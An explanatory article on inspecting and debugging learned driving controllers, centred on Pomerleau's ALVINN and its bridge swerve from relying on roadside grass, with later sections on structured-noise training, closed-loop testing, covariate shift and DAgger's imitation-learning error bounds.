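# Inspecting and debugging learned neural-network controllers: methods and lessons from early driving systems

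## What is a learned driving controller, and why is it hard to debug?

A learned driving controller, which researchers also call a policy, is a neural network that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into steering and speed commands. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training method, but they don't write its driving rules. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the commands are right often enough to be useful. When the controller later makes a mistake, engineers have no written rule to check for the cause.

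Many such controllers start with imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what a human or other expert driver did. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a car records camera images and the driver's steering at the same instants. The steering serves as the label, or correct answer, for each image. The network produces a steering command from each image, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between that command and the label. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the network drives and receives a higher score for driving better.

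### ALVINN, a controller with 3,994 weights

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is small enough to describe completely. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with cameras and computers. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (1988), took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and learned from simulated pictures of roads. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes the simpler design that followed.

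The van's camera produced an image of 480 by 512 pixels. Software divided this into blocks of 16 by 16 and averaged a random sample of about 3 per cent of the pixels in each block, which reduced the image to 30 by 32. It then rescaled the brightness so that the darkest 5 per cent of pixels became −1, the brightest 5 per cent became +1, and the rest fell in between. The network received only these 960 numbers as input.

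Between input and output sit four hidden units. Each one multiplies the 960 inputs by its own 960 weights, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1:

h = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₆₀x₉₆₀ + b)

The x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, and b is a bias, an extra adjustable number that shifts the point at which the unit's activity changes sign. The 30 output units do the same thing with the activities of the four hidden units. Each output unit stands for one steering direction, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. With one bias for every hidden and output unit, as is usual in networks of this type, the count of adjustable numbers is

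(960 × 4) + (4 × 30) + (4 + 30) = 3,840 + 120 + 34 = 3,994.

Accounts differ slightly on the number of hidden units. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives five for an earlier stage of the project, which would make 4,985 parameters. Four was a practical choice. Pomerleau tried networks with 0 to 70 hidden units. Those with fewer than four steered less accurately, especially on highways, where the important lines take up very few pixels. Larger networks trained more slowly and developed hidden units that duplicated one another.

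The steering direction comes from the shape of the activity across the 30 output units. Suppose the human driver's direction falls halfway between units 18 and 19. During training, each unit's target is exp(−d²/10), where d is its distance from 18.5. The targets form a smooth hill, with 0.98 for units 18 and 19, 0.80 for their outer neighbours, 0.54 for the next pair, and almost zero for the farthest units. On the road, the activities never form a perfect hill, so software uses least squares to fit a hill of the same width to them and takes its peak as the direction to steer. The peak can fall between two units, so 30 units can represent far more than 30 directions. Each direction is an arc, such as a left turn with a radius of 30 metres, and a separate, conventional controller works the steering to follow it.

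Training took about four minutes of human driving. Every two and a half seconds the system added the latest camera image, along with shifted copies of it, to a store of 200 examples and ran the back-propagation algorithm over the whole store. Back-propagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers it. After roughly 100 rounds the van could drive itself on the type of road it had just learned, at up to 55 miles per hour.

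### From ALVINN to the models of 2026

Later systems used the same idea with larger networks. In 2003 and 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA paid for DAVE, a half-metre model truck with two cameras that learned to avoid obstacles off road. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (LeCun, Muller and colleagues, 2005) describes its network, which had about 72,000 parameters, or trainable numbers. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small sets of weights all over the image, so those 72,000 parameters served 3.15 million connections. Two of DAVE's builders, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2015 and began a successor for cars on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) calls it DAVE-2 and reports 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections. It was later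 named PilotNet and grew further. The layer sizes listed in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) imply about 2.6 million weights (10,240 × 256) in a single layer, and the best version drove some 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, when a human had to take control. NVIDIA's more recent Alpamayo models are far larger. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports about 11.08 billion parameters for Alpamayo-R1-10B, nearly 2.8 million times ALVINN's total. Even Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is compact because it has to run on a computer inside the car, has 2 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026).

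The outputs changed too. DAVE-2 produced one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which passes smoothly through zero when the road is straight (the radius itself would be infinite). By 2020 PilotNet produced a path in three dimensions. In an Alpamayo model, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it, a language model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a statement that links a driving decision to its causes. A second component then starts from random noise and refines it step by step into values for acceleration and curvature, which software converts into a path.

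### Recorded-data tests and closed-loop tests

Engineers test all these controllers in two ways. In a recorded-data test, or open-loop test, the controller receives images from logged driving and engineers compare its commands with the driver's, but its commands don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the controller drives on a road or in a simulator, and each command changes the next camera image.

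DAVE shows how little a network's results on recorded images reveal about how well it will drive. On 32,000 recorded pairs of test images, the network's choice among left, straight and right differed from the human's 35.8 per cent of the time. LeCun and colleagues warned against reading that as a crash rate. A driver can often pass an obstacle on either side, and a turn that begins slightly earlier than the human's counts as an error even if it is harmless. They inferred from a plot of 8,000 recorded frames that the robot would have hit very few obstacles. But in 2016 Bojarski and colleagues reported that, in actual driving in complex surroundings, it crashed about every 20 metres.

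Testing a controller on recorded data takes few resources and gives repeatable results, so developers keep using it. But the controller's steering doesn't affect what it sees next. However badly it steers, the next image comes from a car that a human kept in its lane. The DAVE-2 team therefore built a simulator from recorded video. The simulator passed a frame to the network, calculated where the resulting command would have taken the car, and warped the next frame to approximate the view from there. If the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted a takeover and put the car back.

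### Why the weights do not show the fault

Suppose a hand-written lane follower steers left where it should steer right. The programmer can replay the moment, pause the program after each step, compare every value with what it should be, and find the faulty line, perhaps one with a minus sign where a plus belongs. Some faults are harder to find, and a timing error between two modules can take weeks. But each step in the program has a purpose that the programmer can check it against. In the traditional approach to road following, as Pomerleau described it, a person decides which features of the scene matter, writes detectors for them, and writes a method for steering by what the detectors find. A wrong turn must come from one of these three parts or from the way they fit together.

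An engineer can replay ALVINN just as exactly, but this doesn't help much because all the arithmetic is correct. Every pixel feeds all four hidden units and every hidden unit feeds all 30 outputs, so a wrong turn depends on almost four thousand weights together, none of which has a purpose to check it against. In one network that Pomerleau trained, positive activity in the third hidden unit favoured directions from straight ahead to a moderately sharp left, while negative activity favoured either a sharp left or a moderately sharp right. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the other three units contribute at the same moment. Adjusting a weight by hand until the bad turn goes away isn't safe either, because the same weight affects steering everywhere else.

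Larger networks are harder to debug, partly because their layers don't have clearly separate jobs. DAVE-2 had five convolutional layers meant to pick out features and three more layers meant to steer, but Bojarski and colleagues conceded that training the whole network at once left no clean break between the two. The PilotNet team also found that a network usually still produces a usable output after a fair number of its weights are set to zero. In their 2020 account, Bojarski and colleagues wrote that such networks "tend to hide bugs". An error in the design or training tends to make the system work less well without causing a crash or an error message.

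The two projects disagreed about how well people can understand these networks. A central claim of Pomerleau's thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes" and that people can analyse what goes on inside them. Three decades after ALVINN began, the PilotNet team wrote that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability". Network size explains much of the disagreement, since Pomerleau could print every weight of a network on one page and inspect them. The two positions are also about different things, because people can find the cause of a failure without explaining every weight. The PilotNet team still ranked diagnostic tools above network architecture in importance.

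### Where a fault can lie

Bad driving can come from the training data, the labels, the training procedure, the design of the network, the simulator, or the machinery that carries out the commands, so the network itself may not be at fault. ALVINN and its successors had problems with all six.

The DAVE team had hardware trouble from the start. The truck was too small to carry its own computer, so it sent video to a PC by radio and received steering commands the same way. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the project's final report, records that the motors and video transmitters interfered with the command receiver, which the team wrapped in ten layers of aluminium foil, and that the picture kept dropping out on the first radio band they tried. A truck that misses a turn for such reasons may have a good network. In PilotNet, a separate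 program steered the car along the path the network proposed, and this program could hide the network's errors. When engineers made it follow the path more closely, they found flaws in the path.

A controller trained in simulation can fail when it meets conditions the simulator left out. Pomerleau's first training images came from a road generator with nearly 200 adjustable settings, and a network trained on 1,200 of these images drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods. But when the artificial roads curved less than the real one, the network could not handle a sharp bend.

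ALVINN's hill of output activity avoids a fault in another design Pomerleau tried, which had a single output unit running from −1 for sharp left to +1 for sharp right. In that design, evidence for a hard left and evidence for a hard right cancel out, so the van goes straight ahead, which neither supports. On 66 test images, the steering error of the single-output networks was 59 per cent higher than that of the networks with the hill.

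The training procedure can make a network drive badly even when its design and training data are sound. Pomerleau trained two networks on a stretch of path that ended in a long right turn. One learned from each new batch of images and then discarded it. The other kept a store of 200 examples, balanced between left and right steering. Both processed the same number of images. On a different stretch of the path, the second network drove on average 2.7 centimetres to the right of centre. The first averaged 28.9 centimetres to the right because the images of the right turn came last in its training.

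In behaviour cloning, the network learns to copy whatever the driver did, so a driver's lapse of attention can produce wrong labels. At one point Pomerleau had the system discard examples the network already handled well, so that training would concentrate on the hard ones. A driver's mistake looks like a hard example, so it would have stayed in the stored data until the network learned to copy it. Pomerleau added a random chance of removal to clear out such examples.

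That leaves the training data, which can teach the wrong thing even when every image is real and every label is correct. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Inspection showed that its hidden units detected the road only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. The van's swerve at a bridge had a similar cause.

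## Why did an early self-driving vehicle swerve at a bridge?

The swerve happened on a four-lane divided highway. Pomerleau had trained a network by driving about two miles, staying in the left lane to avoid exit ramps. The network then drove for about four miles until it reached a bridge. The training stretch had grass to the left of the road, but the bridge had jersey barriers, which are low concrete walls with sloping sides. The vehicle swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take the wheel.

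The vehicle was probably Navlab II, the successor to the Chevrolet van. Pomerleau wrote in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the van's top speed was 20 miles per hour and that Carnegie Mellon was building a faster vehicle. According to *Autonomous car program developed by Carnegie Mellon*, Navlab II was a US Army Humvee from 1990. For highway driving, Pomerleau limited the network's sharpest turn to an arc with a radius of 100 metres, partly to stop it from darting into the next lane. Even with this limit, a vehicle travelling at 50 miles per hour (22.4 metres per second) could move about 2.5 metres sideways in the first second, about two-thirds of the width of an American highway lane. This estimate uses the approximation v²t²/2r for the sideways distance travelled after t seconds at speed v on an arc of radius r.

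Pomerleau acknowledged that the four good miles were partly luck. The stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. When other vehicles appeared, the network often steered slightly towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against the background. The safety driver did not correct these small swerves. They look like early signs of the same fault, since a passing car's brightness is irrelevant to following a lane.

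### What the network had learned

When ALVINN's software shrank the camera image, it set each pixel's brightness according to how blue it was. Grass reflects little blue light, so on the highway it appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the 30-by-32 image. The yellow line next to it was a thin dark streak, and the white dashes on the other side of the lane were faint.

The camera was fixed and pointed straight ahead, so the triangle of grass grew when the vehicle drifted left and shrank when it drifted right. When the triangle grew, the correct response was to steer right. Only grass filled that corner during the two miles of training, so the triangle's size was a good guide to how sharply to turn. Its size was a spurious feature, one that correlates with the correct action in training but doesn't determine it.

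ALVINN's training method probably strengthened the connection. Fourteen of every fifteen new training images were copies that software had shifted sideways by up to 0.6 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, each with a recalculated steering direction. Pomerleau added these copies so that the network would learn to return to the lane after a mistake. A careful driver hardly strays on a highway, so most of the variation in the triangle's size must have come from the copies. In every copy, both the triangle and the lane lines changed with the correct steering direction, but the lane lines covered far fewer pixels.

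To see which parts of the image the network used, Pomerleau drew a weight diagram. For each of the four hidden units, he laid out the 960 input weights as a grid of squares in the same arrangement as the image. White squares were positive weights, black squares were negative, and grey squares were near zero. All four units had large weights in the upper corners, while the network gave little weight to the centre and bottom of the image, where the road was. The right corner mattered, like the left, because no car had passed through it during training, so it had appeared to be a reliable cue.

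By a rough calculation, a barrier could shift such a unit's activity across almost its whole range. Suppose a hidden unit gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 60 pixels in the left corner. Dark grass, at −1 per pixel, adds −3 to the unit's total, while pale concrete, at +1, adds +3. If the rest of the image contributes little, replacing the grass with concrete raises the unit's activity from tanh(−3) = −0.995 to tanh(3) = +0.995, although the lane has not moved. Under the rule the network had learned, a missing triangle would mean the vehicle was too far right and should steer left, towards the barrier. Pomerleau's account of the run doesn't give the direction of the swerve.

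The same kind of network could learn to follow lane lines. In an earlier experiment, Pomerleau trained an ALVINN network with five hidden units on a two-lane highway, and its weights formed diagonal bands that matched the yellow centre line and the white line along the right edge. The reliance on grass therefore came at least partly from the road and the images, so changing only the network design might not have fixed it.

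### A test with guardrails

Pomerleau checked the explanation on 180 recorded images of a multi-lane highway. In 32 of them, a guardrail on the left appeared as a bright triangle where the grass would have been. For each image, he measured steering error, the difference in curvature between the network's arc and the arc the human was driving. The average error on the guardrail images was more than double the average for the whole set.

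The comparison understates the effect because the full set of 180 pictures includes the 32 with a guardrail. If the average error over the full set is E and the guardrail pictures average 2E, the other 148 average (180 − 32 × 2)E/148, or 0.78E. The error with a guardrail was therefore at least two and a half times the error without one. Pomerleau concluded that the network would have left the road and crashed if he had let it steer along that stretch.

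One weakness of the test is that the guardrail pictures came from particular places, and something else about those places, such as a bend or the light, could have made the pictures harder. A cleaner test would change only the corner of a single picture. Pomerleau had software that could do this. The thesis includes a picture in which he turned the grass from very dark to very light, but he used it to illustrate a training method and did not report how the original network steered on it.

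Such a test would also have addressed another possible cause. ALVINN rescaled each image using that image's darkest and brightest pixels, so a bright barrier that replaces the darkest thing in view can also change the values of the road pixels. This may have caused some of the error, but Pomerleau's eventual repair suggests it wasn't the main cause, because the repair worked by altering one region of a training image at a time.

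### Why random noise made the steering worse

Pomerleau first tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to the training images. If a network relies on accidental details of those images, noise should make the details less useful. Sietsma and Dow had reported in 1991 that this worked on a different problem, in which a network had to identify a wave's frequency from 64 numbers forming the wave. Training with noise cut errors on new waves from 17 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

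Pomerleau trained networks on the same highway images with Gaussian noise added, so each pixel changed by its own random amount drawn from a bell curve. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.2, which is large for pixels that range from −1 to +1. All of these networks steered worse than the one trained without noise, and even the best of them did particularly badly on the guardrail images.

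He could see why in the noisy images, where the lane markings had vanished into the speckle and only the patch of grass was still distinct. When a hidden unit averages n pixels with independent noise of standard deviation s, the noise in the average falls to s/√n. With s = 1, averaging leaves noise of 0.2 for a line that covers 25 pixels but only 0.07 for a patch that covers 225. The noise therefore biased the network toward the grass and away from the lines, although the lines were the better guide.

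In the frequency problem, by contrast, each of the 64 numbers carried part of the wave, so there was no small, dependable detail for the noise to hide. Pomerleau's explanation was that Gaussian noise does not closely resemble the disturbances that occur on a road. Real disturbances are whole objects, such as a guardrail or a truck, that cover a connected region of the image and have roughly uniform brightness.

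### Teaching the network to ignore the roadside

Pomerleau's next method, which he called structured noise, put imitation objects into the training images and took real ones out. The driver's steering direction stayed attached to the altered image as the correct answer. The network thus saw the same lane with the same answer but a different roadside. For each image, each time it came up in training, the software went through these steps:

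1. It left the image alone one time in four, so that the network stayed good at clean images. The other three times, it made one change. Pomerleau found that a network trained with one change per image could also cope with several.
2. It picked a starting pixel at random, with a higher chance for pixels close to either upper corner. Most of the things that come and go beside a highway appear there.
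3. It collected all the connected pixels of similar brightness around the starting pixel. If this region was the size of a plausible object, from a few tens of pixels for a lane marking or guardrail to several hundred for a truck, the software treated it as an object. Otherwise it treated the region as background.
4. If it had found an object, it usually repainted the whole region in a new random brightness. This imitated a change of colour or, if the new brightness matched the surroundings, a disappearance.
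5. If it had found background, it usually painted in a new object of uniform brightness.

Painting in an object requires a shape. Pomerleau took the shapes from the network's own weights. The software chose a hidden unit at random and added pixel i to the new object if

α|wᵢ − wₛ| + (1 − α)d(i, s) < T.

The starting pixel is s, wᵢ and wₛ are the weights from pixels i and s to the chosen hidden unit, d is the distance between the pixels, and T is a limit on growth. The object would be a disc if α were 0, and would include every pixel with a weight close to that of the starting pixel, at any distance, if α were 1. Pomerleau drew α at random between 0.1 and 0.3 for each image, which gave compact shapes that tended to follow the pattern of the weights.

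Basing the imitation objects on the patterns in the network's weights had two advantages. First, the objects slanted realistically without any calculation of camera angles, because the patterns pointed towards the horizon, as the edges of a road and the objects beside it do. One example looks much like a car passing on the right. Second, the objects disturbed the network more. An object that cuts across a pattern of positive and negative weights has little effect because its contributions cancel, while one that follows the pattern changes the hidden unit's activation as much as an object of its size can. Since the weights kept changing during training, the disturbances would have kept matching whatever the network relied on.

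The new weight diagram had small weights in the upper corners. The network now relied mainly on the line along the left edge of its lane and gave little weight to the dashed line on the right, which was often hidden or missing. Its error on the guardrail pictures did not differ significantly from its error on the whole test set.

It also drove across the bridge. Pomerleau reports two runs of slightly over ten miles and one of 21.2 miles, at an average of 45 miles per hour, during which 14 cars passed without disturbing the steering. Dickmanns' group had set the previous distance record for autonomous driving, about 12 miles, on a new stretch of German autobahn closed to other traffic.

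The jump from 4.0 to 21.2 miles is a less precise measure of the improvement than it looks, because 21.2 was the best of three runs. The crossing of the same bridge is better evidence, as are the guardrail pictures, which were the same for both networks.

The longest run ended when the road's width changed significantly and the safety driver had to take over. Pomerleau had not designed structured noise to handle such changes. A guardrail or a passing car leaves enough of the familiar road in view to steer by, but a different kind of road may not. For those cases, his solution was to switch to another network, based partly on estimates of each network's reliability. He traced the first failure to particular weights, but not this one. This second failure is a little puzzling, because the position of the road's right side should have little effect on a network that steers mainly by the left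 line.

### Would more driving have cured the fault?

Pomerleau had a practical reason to train the network on only two miles of driving. He hoped to build a cruise control that also steered, and a driver would not want to spend long training it. He also argued that more driving wouldn't have solved the problem, even with unlimited time. Over many miles of highway, the patch of grass predicts the steering well except at an occasional bridge. Training reduces the total error over all images, so a network can do better overall by using the grass and making a few large mistakes on bridges.

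A simple model shows when this is true. Let y be the correct steering, scaled to have a variance of 1. The lane line gives a reading of y with a random error of variance 0.1. The grass gives y exactly, except in a fraction p of images, where a bridge puts an unrelated value of the same variance in the corner. Suppose the controller steers by a × grass + b × line. The average squared error is smallest when

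a = 0.1(1 − p)/D and b = (1 − (1 − p)²)/D, where D = 1.1 − (1 − p)².

With no bridges in training, a is 1 and b is 0, so the controller uses only the grass. If 1 per cent of the images come from bridges, a is 0.83 and b is 0.17. With the same share of bridges, two hundred miles of driving would give the same weights as two miles, because the weights depend on the proportion p and not on the number of images. If the corner is misleading in a quarter of the images, as it might be with structured noise, a falls to 0.14 and b rises to 0.81.

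This argument depends on the lane line being an imperfect guide to y. If the line gave y with no error, the best value of a would be 0 once the data included a single bridge, and more driving would have fixed the problem. The line was probably an imperfect guide in ALVINN's images, because the software sampled only a few of the camera's pixels and a thin line would have registered unevenly.

The model also leaves out that a network with enough hidden units and enough pictures of bridges could learn an exception, steering by the grass when the corner is dark and by the line when the corner is pale. ALVINN had four hidden units and very little training, so Pomerleau had good reason to doubt that it would learn this. The argument is weaker for a large network trained on a lot of data.

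Experience with snow suggests that the mixture of training images matters more than the distance driven. In ALVINN's images, the road looked brighter than its surroundings without snow and darker with it, and a network trained in one condition could not drive in the other. When Pomerleau trained a single network on images from both conditions, it could drive in both. The same approach might have worked for bridges if he had collected enough images of them and given those images a large share of the training set.

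Pomerleau considered a similar approach. Training only on images where the network disagreed with the driver, or giving large errors extra weight, would make rare situations count for more. He objected that the driver's mistakes would also count for more, that gathering all the kinds of misleading objects would take much longer, and that the network would still have to meet a bridge at least once. The last objection is the strongest argument for structured noise, which can prepare a network for a bridge it has never seen, although someone has to think of the disturbance first. Pomerleau assumed that disturbances come mostly from the edges of the image, and he conceded that in traffic a car directly ahead would cover the centre.

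He did not report training a network on a longer stretch to test this. His argument explains why a small network can learn the wrong rule from any amount of ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that well-chosen data would have failed.

### The swerve as a black-box problem

In his thesis, Pomerleau presents the bridge swerve as a successful diagnosis. He accepted that engineers need to understand a network to predict where it will fail, and he used the weight diagrams to show that they can. But in another network, large weights along one edge of the image didn't fit his explanation, and he concluded that reading weights by eye gives only a rough account of what a hidden unit does. This was partly why he developed a second method, hidden-unit sensitivity analysis.

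Davide Castelvecchi told the story differently in an October 2016 *Nature* article, which *Scientific American* reprinted as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* He opens with the swerve, describing it as Pomerleau's "first tussle with the black-box problem," and argues that the problem has become much harder since. Later in the article, the computer scientist Jeff Clune compares our understanding of such networks to our understanding of the human brain.

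The article and the thesis agree that grass beside the road had become a guide to steering and that a bridge upset it. They differ on several details:

| | Pomerleau's thesis | The *Nature* article |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A four-lane divided highway | City streets, in 1991 |
| Who took the wheel | An unnamed safety driver | Pomerleau |
| How he found the cause | Weight diagrams, the training images and a test with guardrails | Extensive tests of the network's responses to visual stimuli |
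| What happened next | Gaussian noise failed, structured noise worked, and a later network crossed the bridge | No account of a repair |

Some of these differences may not be contradictions. Pomerleau could have been the safety driver. The description of the tests fits sensitivity analysis, in which he showed a network many road images and recorded how its hidden units responded, and he may have used both methods on the bridge problem. The setting is harder to reconcile. The thesis is the better source for the setting, since Pomerleau wrote it within about a year of the events and gave distances and road types, while the article appeared 25 years later. The two accounts may also describe different swerves. Time magazine reported another, in which the Humvee lurched right across both lanes of a highway at 88 kilometres per hour and then left onto the gravel. A graduate student, Todd Jochem,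 took the wheel, and Pomerleau explained that ALVINN was "a little confused".

In 2016 Pomerleau told Castelvecchi that part of his thesis was to "open up the black box", which is consistent with his earlier claim that people can analyse these networks. The article emphasises how hard that was. After Pomerleau found the cause of the swerve, he changed the training and sent a new network over the same bridge. The article leaves out this repair, so a reader could come away thinking that the swerve was only partly explained.

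It is also doubtful that opacity caused the swerve, because a method whose decisions are easy to trace can also steer a vehicle out of its lane. Elsewhere in the thesis, Pomerleau discusses nearest-neighbour matching, which has no hidden units. It finds the stored image most similar to the current one and copies the driver's steering recorded with it, so an engineer can look up which image it used. In his example, the current image shows the lane in the position for driving straight ahead, with a car on the right. One stored image has the lane in the same position but no car. Another has a similar car but was taken when the vehicle was off to one side and the driver had to turn left. The car covers more pixels than the lane markings do, so the method picks the second image and turns left, out of the lane.

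## Why do good scores on recorded driving miss failures on the road?

Pomerleau exposed ALVINN's fault by testing it on recorded guardrail pictures, but he already suspected the fault and knew which pictures to look at. Ordinary recordings contain few such pictures. A human also kept the car in its lane while they were made, so they can't show how a controller steers after its own mistakes.

### How a small error grows

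Suppose a network learned to steer from a careful driver who stayed within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre. Driving alone, it turns slightly too far right, and a second later the car is 30 centimetres off centre. The lane lines now appear at an angle that was rare in training, so the next command is a little worse. Once the car is 60 centimetres off, the view is completely new, and the network may steer further right because the training data contain no example of steering back from there.

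A controller's own driving can lead to situations that differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference covariate shift. At the bridge the surroundings changed, but a drifting car can also produce unfamiliar images on the road it trained on, in the same weather.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Divide a drive into T steps, and let ε be the average probability, per step, that the network's action differs from the expert's while the expert is driving. Each bad step costs at most 1. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. Because an error changes what the network sees next, the cost can grow as εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100,

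εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

εT² = 0.001 × 100² = 10.

The first figure amounts to one bad step in every ten drives, and the second to ten bad steps in every drive.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the squared term. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the controller never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying each loss by its probability and summing over t gives an average loss of 4.9 steps for the same numbers. About 9.5 per cent of drives contain an error, and those drives lose about half their steps on average.

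The loss reaches 10 when the errors come early. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 per cent chance of an error at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. One drive in ten would then lose all 100 steps. On recorded data, this controller would match the expert 99.9 per cent of the time, the same score as a controller that made equally frequent but harmless errors.

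### ALVINN's shifted images and its store of examples

Pomerleau described the same problem in his thesis, 18 years before Ross and Bagnell's bound. He first considered having the driver swerve during training so that the network could learn to return to the centre. But someone would have had to switch the learning off as the car left the centre and back on as it returned, or the network would have learned to swerve too. Training would also have required many swerves, which are dangerous in traffic.

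He produced the swerves in software instead, with the shifted and rotated copies that later strengthened ALVINN's reliance on grass. For each pixel of a copy, the software worked out which point on the ground the camera would have seen from the new position, assuming flat ground, and looked up that point in the real image. The new steering direction had to lead to the place the driver was heading for, two to three seconds ahead. The radius of that arc is

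r = (l² + d²)/2d,

where l is the distance ahead and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up if it went straight on. At 20 miles per hour, the van covers about 22 metres in two and a half seconds. If the driver is going straight and the copy moves the van 0.6 metres to the left, the correct answer for the copy is a right turn with a radius of about 404 metres.

The shifted copies introduced another fault. A camera further to the right would have seen some ground outside the real picture, so the software had to fill in the missing pixels. The first method copied the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the lane line sideways. The length of the smear closely tracked how far the software had shifted the image, and therefore the correct steering, so the network learned to use it. Real images have no smears, and the network drove poorly. Pomerleau then filled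 in the gaps along lines parallel to the van's heading, because real road markings usually run that way. On 100 real images, the average steering error fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2. A test on recorded data was enough to reveal this fault because the smears were in the training copies but not in the test images.

Pomerleau's test of the store of old examples also included a network trained only on live camera images. All three networks trained on 150 metres of a paved bicycle path and then drove another 100 metres at 4 miles per hour.

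| Training images | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera images only | Ran off the right side | — |
| Live images and shifted copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Live images, shifted copies and a store of 200 examples | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

The standard deviation measures how much the van wandered around its average position. The store reduced it by about three-quarters and removed most of the pull to the right.

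The experiment is less clear about covariate shift. Pomerleau thought that the network trained only on live images left the path because it had overlearned the right turn at the end of its training. He didn't report results for a network trained with the store but without the copies, which would have shown how much of the failure came from a lack of recovery examples. The comparison also rests on a single short stretch of path.

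### Collecting corrections where the learner goes wrong

ALVINN's copies covered the errors Pomerleau had anticipated, up to 0.6 metres and 6 degrees. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to find out which errors a network actually makes. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

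1. Train a network on the expert's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the correct action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new network on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the network that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the network's commands control the car, so the car follows even a bad command. The expert's answers serve only as labels. In early rounds the expert can drive part of the time, because a very poor network would otherwise fill the collection with situations that a better one would never reach.

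Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A linear controller steered from images of 25 by 19 pixels. When it trained only on the human player's laps, more laps did not improve it, because they were all similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart had stopped falling off. With an earlier method that gradually blended new controllers into the expert's control, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

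The second game, Super Mario Bros., is an even clearer case of missing examples. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller that learned from it sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of jumping from that position. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and later controllers learned to get free.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound. Suppose a single error adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uεT, with ε measured in the situations the controller itself gets into. With u = 5 and the earlier numbers, this comes to 0.5 instead of 10. But if an error cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again. That is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* could prove that no algorithm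 avoids quadratic growth without further assumptions, even one that can consult the expert as it goes.

DAgger is also harder to run on a public road than in a game, because step 2 has an unreliable network drive a real car. While it drives, the expert has to give sensible steering directions through a wheel that has no effect on the car.

### Newer theory points in both directions

The quadratic bound, εT², grows with the square of the drive's length, T, if the error rate per step, ε, stays the same. Holding ε fixed can exaggerate the effect of length, because a longer demonstration also gives the network more examples to learn from. Suppose the chance of an error somewhere in the drive stays at about 10 per cent when T rises from 100 to 200 steps. Then ε falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, and εT² rises from 10 to 20. The share of the drive that the controller could lose stays at 10 per cent.

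A 2024 result by Foster and colleagues weakens the quadratic claim further. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises the result as showing that the length of the task may do no harm if training minimises log-loss. This measure, common in training language models, penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability.

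But these results suit tasks with discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence or the next move in chess, where a network can match the expert exactly. Steering is continuous, so a network that steers 2.01 degrees when the expert steers 2.00 has taken a different action. If every such difference counts as an error, ε is close to 1 even for an excellent network, and the bound gives no useful limit.

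For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a much worse result. On some tasks, any smooth, deterministic learner makes larger errors when it controls the machine than it makes on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the machine settles by itself after a disturbance and the expert's commands vary smoothly with the situation. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.05, for example, a deviation of 1 centimetre would grow to 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

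The proof involves two possible machines and a learner with too few demonstrations to tell which one it is controlling. Each expert's corrections stabilise that expert's own machine but destabilise the other. Both machines settle without help, so doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that copies the demonstrations well therefore has to destabilise one of the machines. In simulations of a difficult case, random commands and no commands both eventually gave smaller errors than every learned controller.

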